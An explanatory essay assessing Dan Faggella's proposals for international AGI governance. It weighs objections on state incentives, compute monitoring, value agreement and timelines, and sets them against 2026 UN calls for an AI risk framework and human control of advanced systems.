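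Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, comes closest to Faggella's starting point. In The Trajectory's *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, he says that technologies that give new power create races to exploit it, which tend to end badly without coordination. The episode summary does not attribute a posthuman goal to him.

Faggella's recent statements are mostly about the future AGI should lead to. He told WIRED in 2025 that his San Francisco symposium focused on the posthuman transition and "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal, more crudely, that humans will not remain the centre of moral value until the end of the universe. On regulation, TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports only that he wants the right amount. The Trajectory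 still covers who holds power over AGI, which posthuman future to aim for and what to do about it, so his case has probably not changed much in outline. It is less clear which institution he would now choose, because the episode summaries give only his guests' proposals.

### Objections and his replies

If states are as selfish as Faggella says, the strongest have little reason to join in international governance. In the SDG essay, he predicts that countries and companies with the best technology will oppose it, and that if it comes anyway they will want permanent seats like those on the UN Security Council. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes a similar impasse. In its account, the US has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers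 a model learns in training.

Faggella replies that we should accept selfishness and find an international order that broadly benefits everyone while hedging against selfish motives. He does not say what would make such an order attractive to Washington or Beijing. He also notes that many people once thought the United Nations impossible, but it took a world war to create it, and Chatham House thinks durable AI governance may also emerge only in response to a crisis. Faggella admits in "We Unite or We Fight" that united governance may be impossible without a war, and that humanity might not survive one.

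In May, after Chatham House published its March paper, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Before a session planned for September, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to discuss loss of control over AI models and the pace of development. It did not expect a treaty, and it mentioned a report denying that the AI discussion would happen.

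The second difficulty is monitoring. Faggella says AI is "just code", and nobody can inspect every computer. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon with sand and a microwave oven, so controlling rare materials would be useless. His answer is to monitor proxies, or visible signs of the research. He names none, but for the largest AI models the obvious candidate is computing power. Chatham House notes that a handful of companies make the chips and run the data centres, and cites a projection that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital. A project that size would be hard to hide. But computing power becomes a less reliable proxy as better chips and methods make smaller projects dangerous, and tracking it would not reveal a secret brain-implant programme.

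Experts are lukewarm about going further. Emerj reports that 299 futurists rated several models of AGI governance for the Millennium Project. The best-supported model, a body drawn from several kinds of institution, scored only 51%, and a plan to confine the most powerful chips to international computing centres scored 42%.

Agreement on goals may be the hardest part, and Faggella calls it "probably impossible". He accepts that there is no universal standard of right and wrong but hopes that most people could still more or less agree on which scenarios are preferable, though his own events suggest otherwise. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, tells an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. If guests Faggella had picked could not agree on whether humanity should have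 a successor, the world's governments are unlikely to. They might agree on outcomes to avoid, such as extinction, which is another reason to start with transparency.

### The case in 2026

Faggella's window of 2040 to 2060 now looks late. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, cited in *AGI Governance Through Multi Sovereign Deterrence*, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, which is within that window. But AI has advanced very quickly since those researchers answered. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, the former OpenAI employee argues that AGI could arrive by 2029. Faggella's forecast, however, is for "super-powerful" AI, which may come somewhat after AGI.

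An earlier date would strengthen his argument that governments need to act, but it would make his plan less practical, because nations could hardly agree on ultimate values and then work back through two centuries of scenarios in three years. Inspecting the largest AI projects is at least conceivable in that time.

The UN is now asking for something similar. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wants credible, independent oversight, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that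 countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

This covers much of what Faggella means by transparency but leaves out steering, since none of it requires nations to decide what should follow humanity. The summit's participants called for an initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Faggella had predicted that weaker countries would ask for a share of the research. He had also expected them to favour slower development, but Chatham House finds that many care more about access to AI than about strict rules.

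The next day Guterres addressed the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he discussed AI-driven falsehoods and AI on the battlefield, which are close to the subjects of Faggella's talks, and called for common baselines for the most advanced systems. That call is part of the shift from near-term security to the long term that Faggella had hoped to encourage, though it came several years later than he wanted and no known source credits him with influencing it. Guterres was also asking for human control rather than a worthy successor.
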